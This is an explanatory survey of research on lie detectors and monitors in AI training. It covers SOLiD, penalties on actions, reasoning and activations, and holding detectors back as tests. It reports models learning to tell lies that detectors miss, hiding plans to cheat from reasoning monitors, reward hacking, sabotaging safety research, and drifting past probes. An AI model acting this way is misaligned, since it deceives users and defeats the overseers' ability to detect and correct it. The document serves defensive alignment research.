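Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give a training method that repeatedly trains a model, puts more weight on the standards that model fails, and finally picks at random among all the trained models. It relies on the strong assumptions that some single model meets practically every standard by a margin, and that training comes close to the best possible result for any weighting of the standards. Even if both hold, with 120 standards and a net margin of 0.1, the theorem's guarantee requires nearly 25,000 rounds,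 each with its own trained model. This is a worst-case figure, so fewer rounds might be enough in practice.

The training guarantee covers only the standards used in training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many standards a learner needs to do well on unseen ones, except in simple cases such as choosing from a fixed, finite list of models. Their results also assume that developers draw the standards independently from a distribution that represents what they want. They suggest that an AI agent could write the standards cheaply, but acknowledge that it might miss the same problems as the model being trained. If none of the agent's 120 standards covered deleting backups, a model could pass them all and still delete backups.

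## A lie detector that helps label training data

Experts recognise some lies that cheaper labellers miss, but few developers can afford to have experts check every answer. If a cheaper labeller prefers a convincing lie to the truth, a reward model trained on that choice will reward lying. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tests a compromise called SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors). Experts label a small set of answers, developers train a lie detector on those labels, and experts then review only the answers that the detector flags.

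The policy may learn to tell the lies that the detector misses, even though the detector influences it only through the labels.

### From 3,250 examples to a trained policy

Cundy and Gleave used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash to build DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples. Each example gives an AI assistant a role and several pieces of information, at least one of them awkward, followed by a user's question and two possible answers. In one example, a faulty filter has led an app to recommend unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. In the truthful answer, the assistant reports the incident, and in the deceptive one, it says the recommendations have been working normally.

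The researchers called an answer deceptive if it directly contradicted the information given to the assistant. Labellers therefore don't have to guess what a model intended, which makes these lies much easier to label than sabotage that could look like a mistake.

Most of the experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and followed these steps:

1. Set aside 3,250 examples, 5% of the data, with their correct labels. These stand in for the expert labels.
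2. Run the original model on both answers in each of these examples and record its activations in the middle layer at the end of the answer. Train a linear probe on nine-tenths of the examples, and use the rest to set the threshold for flagging a lie.
3. Run the probe on the answers in another 58,500 examples. Send flagged answers to the expensive labeller and the rest to the cheap one.
4. Give a truthful answer a reward of 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1. Use the Bradley-Terry formula to draw a preferred answer from each pair at random.
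5. Train the original model on the preferred answers for one pass, which produces the reference model.
6. Train the policy on the preferences, starting from the reference model.
7. Test the policy on the remaining 3,250 examples, with GPT-4o judging whether its answers are deceptive.

No people took part in steps 3 and 4. The rewards simulate a cheap labeller who tends to prefer lies and an expensive one who strongly dislikes them.

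The researchers compared two ways of training the policy. DPO trains directly on the labelled pairs. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is *on-policy*, meaning that the policy learns from answers it has written itself. The policy writes eight answers to a prompt, a reward model trained on the preferences scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

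The probe was very accurate on DolusChat, with an AUC of 0.993. It caught roughly 70% of lies at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and about 91% at a rate of 1%. Catching more than 99% meant flagging over 10% of truthful answers. Every false positive takes up an expert's time, so developers have a financial reason to accept a lower true positive rate.

### How often the labels favour a lie

With these rewards, as in the earlier Bradley-Terry example, an undetected lie beats the truth in about 73% of comparisons and a detected lie in about 12%. Cundy and Gleave report 5% for detected lies, but their formula gives 12%, which Hollinsworth and colleagues use in the follow-up study.

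The overall share of labels that favour the lie depends on how many lies the detector catches:

share favouring the lie = 0.12 · TPR + 0.73 · (1 − TPR)

The share of labels that favour the lie falls below one half once the detector's true positive rate (TPR) passes about 38%, and is only about 30% at a TPR of 70%. Even with a mediocre detector, then, a policy that learned only which kind of answer the labels usually favour should be honest.

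With GRPO, more than 85% of the policy's answers were deceptive once the TPR fell below roughly 70–75%. Before this training, the model was deceptive about 22% of the time. With DPO, the deception rate stayed below 25% at realistic TPRs. The table shows three policies that the researchers examined closely, each on 100 prompts.

| Training method | Detector's TPR | Labels favouring the lie | Deceptive answers from the policy |
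|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 38% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 15% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 23% | 15% |

### Finding the lies that pay

The 38% threshold applies to the average lie in the dataset, but an on-policy method can find lies that earn more reward than the average lie. Suppose the policy writes five truthful answers, two lies the detector would catch and one it would miss, and the reward model has learned the intended rewards exactly. The average reward is 0.625. Each truthful answer is 0.375 above the average and the missed lie is 1.375 above it, so training reinforces that lie much more strongly than it reinforces each truthful answer.

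The policy soon stops telling lies that the detector catches. If the next group has seven truthful answers and one undetectable lie, the average score is 1.125. Truthful answers now score below average, so training makes them less likely.

DPO gives the model much less opportunity to find such lies. It uses one fixed pair of answers per question, both written by other models, so the model's own lies are never scored during training. The model can still learn to lie from the labels, which favour lies more often when the detector is weak. Its deception rate rose gradually as the TPR fell, roughly in line with the share of labels that favoured the lie. Both methods used the same prompts and preferences, so Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to the algorithms.

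Even a detector with a TPR of 90% misses one lie in ten, so a policy that explores should eventually find some of those lies. A shortage of examples seems to have protected the policy by keeping the reward model from learning which lies the detector missed.

Cundy and Gleave tested this with a stronger reward model, which learned from the rewards themselves instead of the preferences. When the detector's TPR rose from 70% to 88%, the share of undetected lies that this model recognised fell from about 55% to about 35%, and the policy's deception rate fell from about 90% to about 25%. They doubt that such a modest change in the reward model could explain the whole drop in deception. But with this reward model, the policy needed a more accurate detector to stay honest than it did with the ordinary one.

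Some of the honesty at high TPRs therefore depended on a reward model that had learned little about the detector's mistakes. This protection is fragile, because a better reward model could learn those mistakes from fewer examples.

### What the evasive answers looked like

The researchers ran the probe on the original model as it read the policy's answers, so the policy could lower the probe's score only by changing the wording of its answers, not by changing its own activations.

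In one example, a virtual museum's AI has invented an exhibit about a company's environmental record, and a visitor asks whether anyone has independently verified the company's efforts. The probe put the probability that a plain "yes" was a lie above 0.9999, and the score stayed above 0.999 when the researchers translated the lie into Russian or made it rhyme. But the score fell to 0.07 when they wrote a lie using words common in truthful answers, such as "unfortunately". An answer from a GRPO policy, which claimed that the exhibit was based on public reports and needed no independent verification, scored even lower, at 0.0006.

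Many lies from the policy trained with the 57% detector scored just below the threshold for being flagged, but well above typical truthful answers. Developers could catch many of these lies by lowering the threshold, but they would also flag more truthful answers.

### How the KL penalty affected honesty

When the detector's TPR was about 70%, the strength of the KL penalty, β, largely determined whether the GRPO policy lied. Stronger penalties reduced its deception rate towards zero. With β below 0.05, about 90% of its answers were undetected lies. At 0.001, the answers were also badly degraded, and all of them followed one template that began with a note about responding cautiously. When the TPR was about 90%, the penalty mattered much less, and with DPO it made no significant difference.

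The usual setting of β was 0.1, which makes the penalty fairly weak. Under the formula for the optimal policy given earlier, an extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by exp(1/β), or about 22,000 when β is 0.1. If the reward model had predicted exactly which lies the detector missed, most of the optimal policy's answers would have been undetected lies, even if only one in 10,000 of the reference model's answers were. The penalty worked as well as it did partly because the reward model was imperfect and training stopped short of the optimum.

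Cundy and Gleave recommend a TPR above 90%, a strong penalty, an honest reference model and methods that explore less. Some of this advice conflicts with common practice, because on-policy methods usually perform better than DPO and developers of reasoning models have been using weaker and weaker penalties.

### Counting the expert labels

The 5% of the data used to train the detector is only part of the cost, because experts also review every flagged answer. Cundy and Gleave count the total as

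expert labels = n / f + N · (TPR · f + FPR · (1 − f))

where n is the number of lies needed to train the detector, f is the share of answers that are lies, and N is the number of answers to label. The first term grows as lies become rarer, because experts have to read more answers to find enough of them.

The paper compares SOLiD with giving the same number of expert labels to answers chosen at random. The table uses 120,000 answers and a TPR of 80%. Its last column gives the average reward for a lie under random checks, recalculated here from the paper's formula because the published values don't match it.

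| Share of lies | Lies used for training | FPR | Labels to train the detector | Labels for flagged answers | Reward for a lie, random checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,000 | 1% | 6,000 | 48,600 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 3,000 | 1% | 30,000 | 10,680 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 300 | 5% | 3,000 | 15,000 | 1.55 |

If half the answers are lies, as in DolusChat, SOLiD needs 54,600 expert labels, enough to check 46% of all the answers. Checking that many answers at random already brings the average reward for a lie below the 1 point for the truth, so honesty earns more than lying even without the detector.

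SOLiD has a clear advantage only in the last case, where its average reward for a lie is −0.4, while random checks would reward lying more than honesty. That detector is less accurate than the others, but it needs a tenth as many lies to train, which saves far more labels than its extra false positives use up. These averages favour SOLiD because they leave out lies that a policy might discover by exploring.

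The method costs much more when lies are rare. If only one answer in 1,000 were a lie, finding 300 lies by random sampling would take about 300,000 expert labels, more than twice the number of answers in the dataset. Developers would probably have to write lies themselves or instruct a model to produce them, and a detector trained on those might not recognise lies that a model tells without being instructed to.

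### Models with up to 405 billion parameters

The 2025 experiments showed no clear trend across models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. In 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated the process with five Llama models, from 1 to 405 billion parameters, and six Qwen models, from 0.6 to 32 billion. They used another on-policy method, similar to GRPO, and continually adjusted the KL penalty so that every policy moved about the same distance from its reference model.

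It wasn't obvious whether larger models would help. Their activations should make lies easier to detect, but their reward models should also be better at learning which lies the detector misses.

The main measure was *undetected deception*, the share of a policy's answers that are deceptive but not flagged by a detector with a fixed threshold. For detectors with a true positive rate (TPR) of 99%, undetected deception fell from 34% with the smallest Llama model to 14% with the largest. The 405-billion-parameter model had only one training run per setting, but for TPRs of at least 80% the trend was significant even without that model. At lower TPRs the evidence was weaker, especially for Qwen.

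Larger reward models learned a stronger preference for undetected lies when the TPR was 80% or less. But larger models were also more honest before training, which seems to have made up for this. The smallest models initially gave deceptive answers about 80% of the time and the largest less than 20%. In a statistical analysis, the reference model's deception rate was about as closely linked to the final result as the reward model's preference for undetected lies.

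Some of the fall from 34% to 14% reflects better starting models rather than better oversight. When the detector's TPR was 90% or more, the larger models ended with less undetected deception than their reference models, which is a real success given that the labeller usually prefers lies. However, about one in seven of the largest model's answers was still an undetected lie.

The follow-up also suggests that the 2025 deception rates were too low. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave the GPT-4o judge stricter instructions that covered misleading omissions, and compared the old and new instructions on 200 answers from a policy trained with a TPR of 70%. The judge classified 57.5% of the answers as deceptive under the old instructions and 74% under the new ones. A person who reviewed the 33 disagreements without seeing either verdict called 28 of them deceptive.

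In one case, a museum curator asked whether the collection was ready for a gala. The policy mentioned a new desk but left out that a prized Ming vase was probably counterfeit. Training had evidently taught the policy to omit bad news, a kind of deception that the old judge often missed. The new judge isn't fully reliable either. It agreed with a person on 86% of a separate sample of 50 answers.

### Rejecting flagged answers without an expert

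A variant called SOLiD-Defer gives every flagged answer a reward of −1 without asking an expert whether it is a lie, so it needs experts only to train the detector. For the dataset in which half the answers are lies, this reduces the number of expert labels from 54,600 to 6,000.

The two versions differ only when the detector flags a truthful answer. In the standard version, an expert corrects the mistake, while SOLiD-Defer gives the answer the same reward as a detected lie. In tests with the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, both versions ended with about 10–20% undetected deception when the detector's true positive rate (TPR) was 90% or more.

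In their early test of SOLiD-Defer, Cundy and Gleave found that one policy trained with a true positive rate of about 95% lied much more than the others. They suspected that the false positives had helped the reward model learn how the detector worked. Hollinsworth and colleagues looked for the same effect with a detector that flagged about half of the 8-billion-parameter model's truthful training answers, but deception was no higher than with the standard version.

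The labels may explain part of this result, because they can be much noisier and still mostly favour the truthful answer. Suppose the detector catches 99% of lies and flags half of all truthful answers, and its errors on the two answers in a pair are independent. If it flags both, the preferred answer is chosen at random. Across all pairs, the truthful answer is preferred about 69% of the time, compared with 87% when an expert corrects the false positives.

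However, false positives can do other damage. For example, if the detector tends to flag truthful answers that mention bad news bluntly, SOLiD-Defer will teach the policy to avoid saying it bluntly. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not measure how training affected the model's other abilities. They recommend that developers use SOLiD-Defer instead of the full method when the false positive rate is low.

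### Detectors trained on other lies

In those experiments, the detector was usually trained on the same kind of conversation that it later classified. To see how well detectors work on new data, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained them on two other datasets and tested them on DolusChat. MASK has 1,000 examples in which a model is under pressure to lie, such as a company's customer service assistant answering questions about forced labour. TrueFalseFacts has 612 simple statements, half of them false. The table gives the share of truthful DolusChat answers that each detector flagged when its TPR was 90%.

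| Detector trained on | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 43% to 67% |
| TrueFalseFacts | 14% | not reported |

The policies trained with these detectors were about as honest as those trained with the DolusChat detector, because the detectors caught the same share of lies. But these detectors produced more false positives. Suppose a developer has 120,000 answers, 10% of them lies, and uses a Qwen detector with an FPR of 43%. Experts would review 46,440 truthful answers along with 10,800 lies, so about four in five reviews would be unnecessary. With the DolusChat detector, they would review only about 2,050 truthful answers.

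Developers would also find it harder to choose the threshold in a real project. The comparison fixes the TPR at 90% on DolusChat, and checking that figure requires labelled lies from DolusChat. A developer who borrowed a detector because they lacked such labels wouldn't know how many lies it missed.

The source of the text mattered as well as the subject. The answers in DolusChat are short and come from other AI models, but a developer may want to label answers written by the model being trained. The researchers therefore had the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models write new answers to the DolusChat prompts. To get enough lies, they added instructions, such as one telling the model it was on a special mission to deceive the user. Another model then checked whether each answer was truthful or deceptive.

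A detector trained on the original DolusChat answers did badly on the new ones. At high TPRs, it flagged more than half of the 8-billion-parameter model's truthful answers, although the prompts had not changed. For the 70-billion-parameter model, training the detector on the model's own answers kept the false positive rate about as low as in the original setup, up to a TPR of 90%. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore advise developers to match the detector's training data to the answers it will classify, and consider this the most important choice in using the method.

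### Real labellers and hidden lies

The simulated cheap labeller prefers an undetected lie 73% of the time, however obvious the lie is. Real people would reject many obvious lies and accept more of the subtle ones. If the detector also misses mostly subtle lies, it and the labellers would miss the same lies, and training would push the policy towards subtle lies more strongly than the simulation suggests.

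Every pair in the preference data also contains one truthful answer and one lie, while pairs in real preference data often contain two honest answers of different quality. Cundy and Gleave point out that the main reason to use cheap labellers is that they can tell a helpful honest answer from an unhelpful one. DolusChat doesn't measure helpfulness, so the experiments don't show whether a policy can become more helpful while staying honest.

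The lies are also unusually easy to check, because the conversation contains the facts that contradict them. A language model that reads the whole conversation can find them without a probe, and Hollinsworth and colleagues expect it to outperform one. Probes would be more useful for lies about information that only the lying model has, but neither study included any.

The detector also caught only 9% of the lies that the 8-billion-parameter Llama model told without being instructed to deceive, and only 2% of those from the 70-billion-parameter model. Its overall AUCs on the models' own answers were still high, at 0.94 and 0.98, because more than 90% of the lies in the test set were instructed. The formula for the labels implies that if all lies were like the uninstructed ones, about 70% of comparisons would favour the lie, almost as many as with no detector.

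However, these uninstructed lies may be a poor test of the detector. Many relied on omission or euphemism, and some revealed the damaging fact almost as clearly as the truthful answer. In one pair, it was clear from both answers that explosives had passed through a checkpoint undetected, and the detector gave them nearly the same score. Some of the misses may therefore be due to doubtful labels rather than a failure of the detector.

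Neither study covered reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. In *Did you lie*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 such models to hide something from users, such as knowing the user's gender, and tested lie detectors on them. The models' written reasoning mentioned the hidden fact, which is evidence that their denials were lies and not mistakes.

When the researchers only instructed models to lie, detectors worked better on more capable models, as in the earlier results for larger Llama models. Lies that models had been trained to tell were much harder to detect. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies and the share of truthful answers classified correctly, so guessing scores 50%. The median balanced accuracy of detectors that did not read the models' reasoning, including two probes, fell from 81–85% on instructed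 lies to 50–65% on trained ones.

A judge that read the models' reasoning still scored 82%. This judge had an advantage, because the researchers had used the same reasoning to confirm that the models were lying. One of the probes worked well when the researchers instructed a model to hide the user's gender, but did much worse on models trained to hide it. The training itself seems to have made the lies harder for that probe to detect.

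## Penalising what a detector flags, or keeping the detector as a test

In SOLiD, the lie detector affected the policy only through the labels it helped to produce. Developers can use a detector more directly by lowering the reward whenever it flags something. They can also leave it out of training and run it on the finished model as a test. Both uses need the same labels and classifier, but a model trained with the penalty may score low only because it has learned to avoid being flagged.

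### Penalties on actions

A penalty on actions makes cheating less profitable, and simple arithmetic shows how large it has to be. Suppose a coding agent earns 1 point when its program passes the tests. Honest work passes 30% of the time and cheating always passes. If each flag costs P points, honesty earns more than cheating when

0.3 − FPR · P > 1 − TPR · P

or P > 0.7 / (TPR − FPR). With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, a penalty of 0.8 is enough. For a subtler cheat that the classifier catches only 10% of the time, the penalty has to be about 7.8, and false alarms then cost honest work a quarter of its average reward. If the classifier flags a cheat no more often than honest work, no penalty is large enough.

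The most favourable evidence comes from Anthropic. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat at programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage safety research.

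One of the three remedies that worked was to prevent the cheating, which could be done by penalising the model when a classifier recognised it. This suggests that a good penalty on one kind of action can prevent much wider harm. But the researchers knew in advance which cheats the model was likely to use, which made cheating unusually easy to detect. Developers who want to penalise sabotage that looks like a mistake don't know in advance what forms it is likely to take.

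### Penalties on written reasoning

A reasoning model's written thinking, called its *chain of thought*, often reveals a plan to cheat. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI had GPT-4o monitor a more capable model working on programming tasks. GPT-4o caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning, but 60% when it saw only the model's actions.

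The researchers then added the monitor's assessment of the reasoning to the reward. After a little training, the agent became more capable and better behaved. After more training, it still cheated at a significant rate, but its reasoning no longer revealed its intention to cheat. This made the monitor much less useful for both penalising cheating and detecting it.

The design probably made this outcome more likely, because the monitor that supplied the penalty saw the agent's reasoning but not its output. An agent that cheated without mentioning it in its reasoning avoided the penalty and kept the reward for passing the tests.

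Google saw a similar change after an accident. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty meant to discourage cheating also reached the model's written reasoning. The run did not contribute to Gemini 4 Argon or any other production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results:

| Measure | Change during training |
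|---|---|
| Words about cheating in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with cheating | up 26% |
| Share of cheats that the reasoning did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the number of cheats rose by the same 26%, there were 126 cheats at the end for every 100 at the start. Cheats that the model didn't mention then rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. The large fall in words about cheating therefore exaggerates how much the penalty reduced even the cheats that the model discussed openly. A developer who tracked only those words would have seen a large improvement while cheating became more common.

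In a comparable Google run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, the amount of talk about cheating stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop talking about cheating, although it comes from one small run and its comparison. Anthropic has also accidentally exposed its models' reasoning to training penalties more than once.

Some rewards for written reasoning do not make it harder to monitor. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*, found this for rewards that do not conflict with the reward for the final answer. A conflict arises if the tests reward a cheat while the monitor penalises any mention of it, because a model can earn the reward and avoid the penalty only by cheating without mentioning it. A reward for writing in clear English usually creates no such conflict.

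Developers also can't fully protect the reasoning by hiding it from the monitor and penalising only the output. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways such a penalty can still change the reasoning. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may generalise the habit to its reasoning. Because each word depends on the words before it, safe-looking reasoning can also make a safe-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces both together. The paper's two remedies reduce the problem.

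### Penalties on activations

A probe needs few labels and can sometimes detect a behaviour that its training examples define only roughly. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, used one to reduce *sycophancy*, the habit of agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy. Their probe read a reward model's activations while the model scored an answer. It therefore measured whether the activations encoded sycophancy, which might have had no effect on the model's score or even raised it.

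They trained and tested the probe on 398 examples from four sources. One source was opinion questions, where "sycophantic" meant agreeing with the user. A probe trained on those alone would have flagged all agreement, including agreement that the earth is round. So the researchers added film reviews that a user had classified correctly or incorrectly, and labelled agreement as sycophantic only when the user was wrong. The other two sources were answers to open questions and comments on poems. The best probe classified 94% of the test examples correctly.

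The new reward subtracts the probe's score S from the original reward R:

new reward = R − λ · S

λ sets the strength of the penalty. Papadatos and Freedman chose it so that the penalty's standard deviation across 32 answers to the same prompt was three-quarters of the original reward's. If the standard deviation were 1 for the reward and 3 for the probe's score, λ would be 0.25.

To measure sycophancy, the researchers asked a language model to comment on each poem three times: once with no opinion from the user, once after the user said they liked the poem, and once after the user said they disliked it. GPT-4 judged whether each of the last two comments was more positive than the first. The sycophancy score was the percentage that were more positive when the user liked the poem, minus the percentage when the user disliked it. For one chat model, Starling-LM, these were 70% and 7%, a gap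 of 63 percentage points.

The researchers then used best-of-n sampling on 300 poems, with up to 32 answers. Choosing from more answers made the comments more sycophantic with the original reward from UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, but less sycophantic with the penalty. In a smaller test, another reward model reduced sycophancy even without the penalty, and adding the penalty reduced it further.

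This is a success for a probe built from about 400 examples. The labels were also cheap, because language models had written many of the examples, and GPT-4's fees for judging the main experiment were $300. However, best-of-32 sampling is a mild form of optimisation, with a KL divergence of about 2.5 from the original model. It changes no weights, so the model could not learn what the probe missed. The test was also fairly familiar, because the probe's training data included 92 comments on poems. Papadatos and Freedman left the effect on general answer quality for later work.

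Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) tested the harder case in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, using deception probes during reinforcement learning. Their models worked on programming tasks where a model could get the reward by fitting a program to the tests instead of solving the problem. The probe took the policy's own activations as input, and its score lowered the reward.

Some policies became honest and solved the problems properly. Others kept cheating and presenting the result as a real solution, but the probe no longer flagged them. The policies became honest when both the penalty for a high probe score and the KL penalty were strong enough. The KL penalty also had a large effect on honesty in the SOLiD experiments.

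Both penalties are needed. If the penalty on deception is weak, cheating still increases the policy's total reward, as in the arithmetic for actions. A weak KL penalty can let the policy move so far from its starting point that its internal representations no longer resemble those the probe was trained on. The models' representations drifted enough during reinforcement learning to make the probes less reliable even when the researchers applied no penalty for deception, so developers who keep a probe purely as a test can't assume that it still works after training.

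Taufeeque and colleagues also argue from theory that, under ordinary reinforcement learning, the penalty does not directly push a policy to disguise its activations. The algorithm receives the probe's score as a single number and uses it to make the whole answer more or less likely. The risks are quite different if developers backpropagate through the probe, because each update then contains precise information about how to change the activations to lower the score.

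### Choosing a model that passes

The alternative is to train several models without the detector and keep one that passes it. The AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott uses a simple example to argue that this is much safer than adding the detector to the reward.

Suppose developers have 1,000 recipes for training an aligned model, but only 10% of them work. They also have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The recipes produce 100 aligned models, of which 90 pass, and 900 misaligned models, of which 90 also pass. Half of the 180 models that pass are therefore aligned, so choosing one of them at random gives a 50% chance of alignment, compared with 10% without the test.

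Suppose developers penalise failing the test during training, and the test is easy to get around because training can turn almost any misaligned model that fails into a misaligned model that passes with only a small change. Nearly all of the 1,000 models then pass. Only about 100 of them are aligned, so a model that passes still has only about a 10% chance of being aligned.

MacDermott compares this to looking for a French speaker. If you stop strangers and ask them to translate a sentence, those who succeed probably speak French. If you announce the sentence in advance and offer a large prize, many of those who succeed will be people who don't speak French but looked up the translation.

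The gain from selection depends heavily on the test and on how many recipes work. The calculation is easiest with odds:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before × (share of aligned models that pass / share of misaligned models that pass)

In the main example, the odds that a model is aligned start at 1 to 9. Aligned models pass 90% of the time and misaligned ones 10%, so a pass raises the odds to even. MacDermott concedes that the result is bleak if 1% of recipes work and aligned models are just twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass, because passing then raises the chance of alignment only from 1% to 2%. The table also gives the average number of models that developers would have to train before one passed.

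| Recipes that work | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Chance of alignment after a pass | Models trained per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% | 5.6 |
| 10% | 90% | 45% | 18% | 2.0 |
| 1% | 90% | 10% | 8% | 9.3 |
| 1% | 90% | 45% | 2% | 2.2 |
| 1%, with two independent tests | 81% | 1% | 45% | 56 |

The last row shows that combining decent tests can make up for a low success rate, provided their mistakes are independent. But a developer would have to train about 56 models to find one that passed both tests. Companies are unlikely to discard 55 full-size models, so developers would need to try their recipes on smaller models and hope that the results carried over.

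### What training on the test could gain

Critics of MacDermott's argument point out that developers already train on many imperfect signs of alignment, such as scores from a reward model trained on human preferences or from a language model that compares answers with written principles. The penalty on cheating in Anthropic's experiment also adds a detector to training. Few people want to remove all of these, so the rule can't be to never train against a detector.

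Ordinary training can weaken the tests that developers hold out. If it has already taught a model to describe itself as honest, asking the model whether it is honest is a poor test, even though nobody deliberately trained against that question.

Training on a sign of alignment can also make more of the resulting models aligned. The main example assumes that it doesn't, because a small change is enough to pass the test. But early in training, a model may be too weak to pass without behaving well. If the good habits it learns then persist, training on the test could be worthwhile even though it makes the test less informative later. The next table compares these possibilities using invented numbers.

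| Use of the test | Aligned before testing | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Chance of alignment after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept out of training | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Used in training, no effect on alignment | 10% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Used in training, moderate effect | 40% | 95% | 50% | 56% |
| Used in training, large effect | 60% | 100% | 100% | 60% |

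In the last row, the detector has become useless as a test, but developers still do better than if they had kept it out of training. They also have to train only one model. If they can afford just one large training run, selection offers little, because if the model fails the test, they can't use it and have no budget to train another.

Nobody knows which row describes a real training run. In the second and fourth rows, every model passes, so the developer sees the same result whether 10% or 60% of the models are aligned. The developer can tell these cases apart only by using evidence unaffected by training. This is the best argument for keeping at least one detector out of training, even for developers who expect training on detectors to help.

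One reply compares models to children. Parents don't avoid teaching a child to behave well in certain situations just to keep those situations as tests. That's true, but parents see their children in thousands of unplanned situations and can draw on their own childhood. Developers have much less evidence of this kind about a new model.

### How repeated selection uses up a test

MacDermott's calculation assumes that each recipe succeeds or fails independently. In practice, the recipes come from the same few researchers, who share data and methods, so most of the recipes may succeed or fail together.

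Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment is fairly easy and 20% of recipes work, and a 50% chance that it is very hard and none do. On average, 10% of recipes still work. If the first model passes the test, the chance that it is aligned is still 50%. But if developers keep training new models until one passes, they will eventually get a pass even in the hard case, where every pass is a mistake, so their overall chance of ending with an aligned model is only 35%. If the first ten models fail and the eleventh passes, the chance that the eleventh is aligned is about 19%.

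A long run of failures is therefore a warning about the whole set of recipes, and developers should still consider it when a model finally passes. A team that tries each recipe several times can also learn which ones tend to fail and improve them, instead of waiting for a lucky result.

Developers also usually adjust a recipe after it fails rather than draw a new one at random, and they prefer a high score to a bare pass. MacDermott accepts that this makes validation more like optimisation than the example suggests, but argues from experience in machine learning that selecting on a test exploits it much less than training on it does.

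A pass is weaker evidence of alignment the more attempts developers make. If they can test each misaligned model up to ten times, making small changes between tests that leave it misaligned but give it a fresh 10% chance of passing, it will pass at least once 65% of the time. Almost every aligned model will also pass. If 10% of training recipes produce an aligned model, the chance that a model that passes is aligned falls from about 50% with one test to about 15% with ten, even though the detector never contributed to a reward.

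The danger is greatest when developers change a model just to get past the detector. If a probe flags a model and the team keeps training it on similar examples until the probe stops flagging it, the team has in effect trained against the probe by hand. Limiting the number of attempts and recording all of them would make a pass easier to interpret.

### Which detectors to hold back

Developers can compromise by training against some detectors and keeping others for testing. This works only if the two groups miss different cases. Suppose developers train against detector A until every model passes it, and 10% of the models are aligned. They then test the models with detector B, which 90% of aligned models pass. If B catches 90% of the misaligned models that got past A, a model that passes B has a 50% chance of being aligned. If B catches only half of them, the chance is 17%. If it catches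 one in ten, the chance is 10%, the same as before the test.

A good score for B before training doesn't show that B will catch the misaligned models that A misses. B may catch 90% of ordinary misaligned models but hardly any of those. Two classifiers trained on the same labels may both learn the labellers' mistakes, such as approving persuasive wrong answers. Two probes that read the same layer of a model may depend on the same features.

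Training a model to evade one kind of monitor may not teach it to evade another. In *Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models* (2025), researchers tried to train models to plant hidden flaws in code without a monitor noticing. When they trained only against a monitor that read the model's reasoning, a separate monitor that read its output could still catch the misbehaviour. This may change as models become more capable.

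It may also matter when developers fit a probe. They could train against one fixed probe, then fit a new one to the finished model only for testing. The new probe may find the relevant information if the activations still contain it in a different form. If developers instead keep fitting new probes during training and penalise whatever each one flags, they are more likely to remove the information that the final probe would need.

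Researchers could measure how far different detectors miss the same faults. One proposal starts with models with known hidden faults and several methods for finding them. Researchers would train against one method, then measure how much the misbehaviour had fallen and how much worse the other methods had become at finding what was left. If the other methods still worked, developers would have some reason to use the first in training and keep the rest as tests. The experiment relies on planted faults, so the results might not apply to faults that arise naturally.

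Many researchers want most of all to avoid training against a model's written reasoning, so that it can still be used to detect misbehaviour. Reading it has revealed misbehaviour that was not visible from actions alone, and a model can usually carry out a complicated plan more easily if it writes the plan down. Researchers worry that companies will gradually give up this evidence for ordinary commercial reasons. A team might penalise reasoning that looks careless or embarrassing, without intending to hide anything serious, and later find that the reasoning reveals little about serious misbehaviour either.

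Developers can also act on what a detector finds without penalising the model for being caught. If the reasoning shows that an agent is exploiting a broken test, they can repair the test and train again, so that cheating earns no reward whether or not the model mentions it. They can also use the flagged cases to write a clearer rule and train on examples of good behaviour under that rule, which gives the model less reason to hide a particular offence. If the detector finds signs of deliberate scheming, some researchers would not deploy the model at all, because they could not reliably tell whether more training had removed the problem or only the signs of it.
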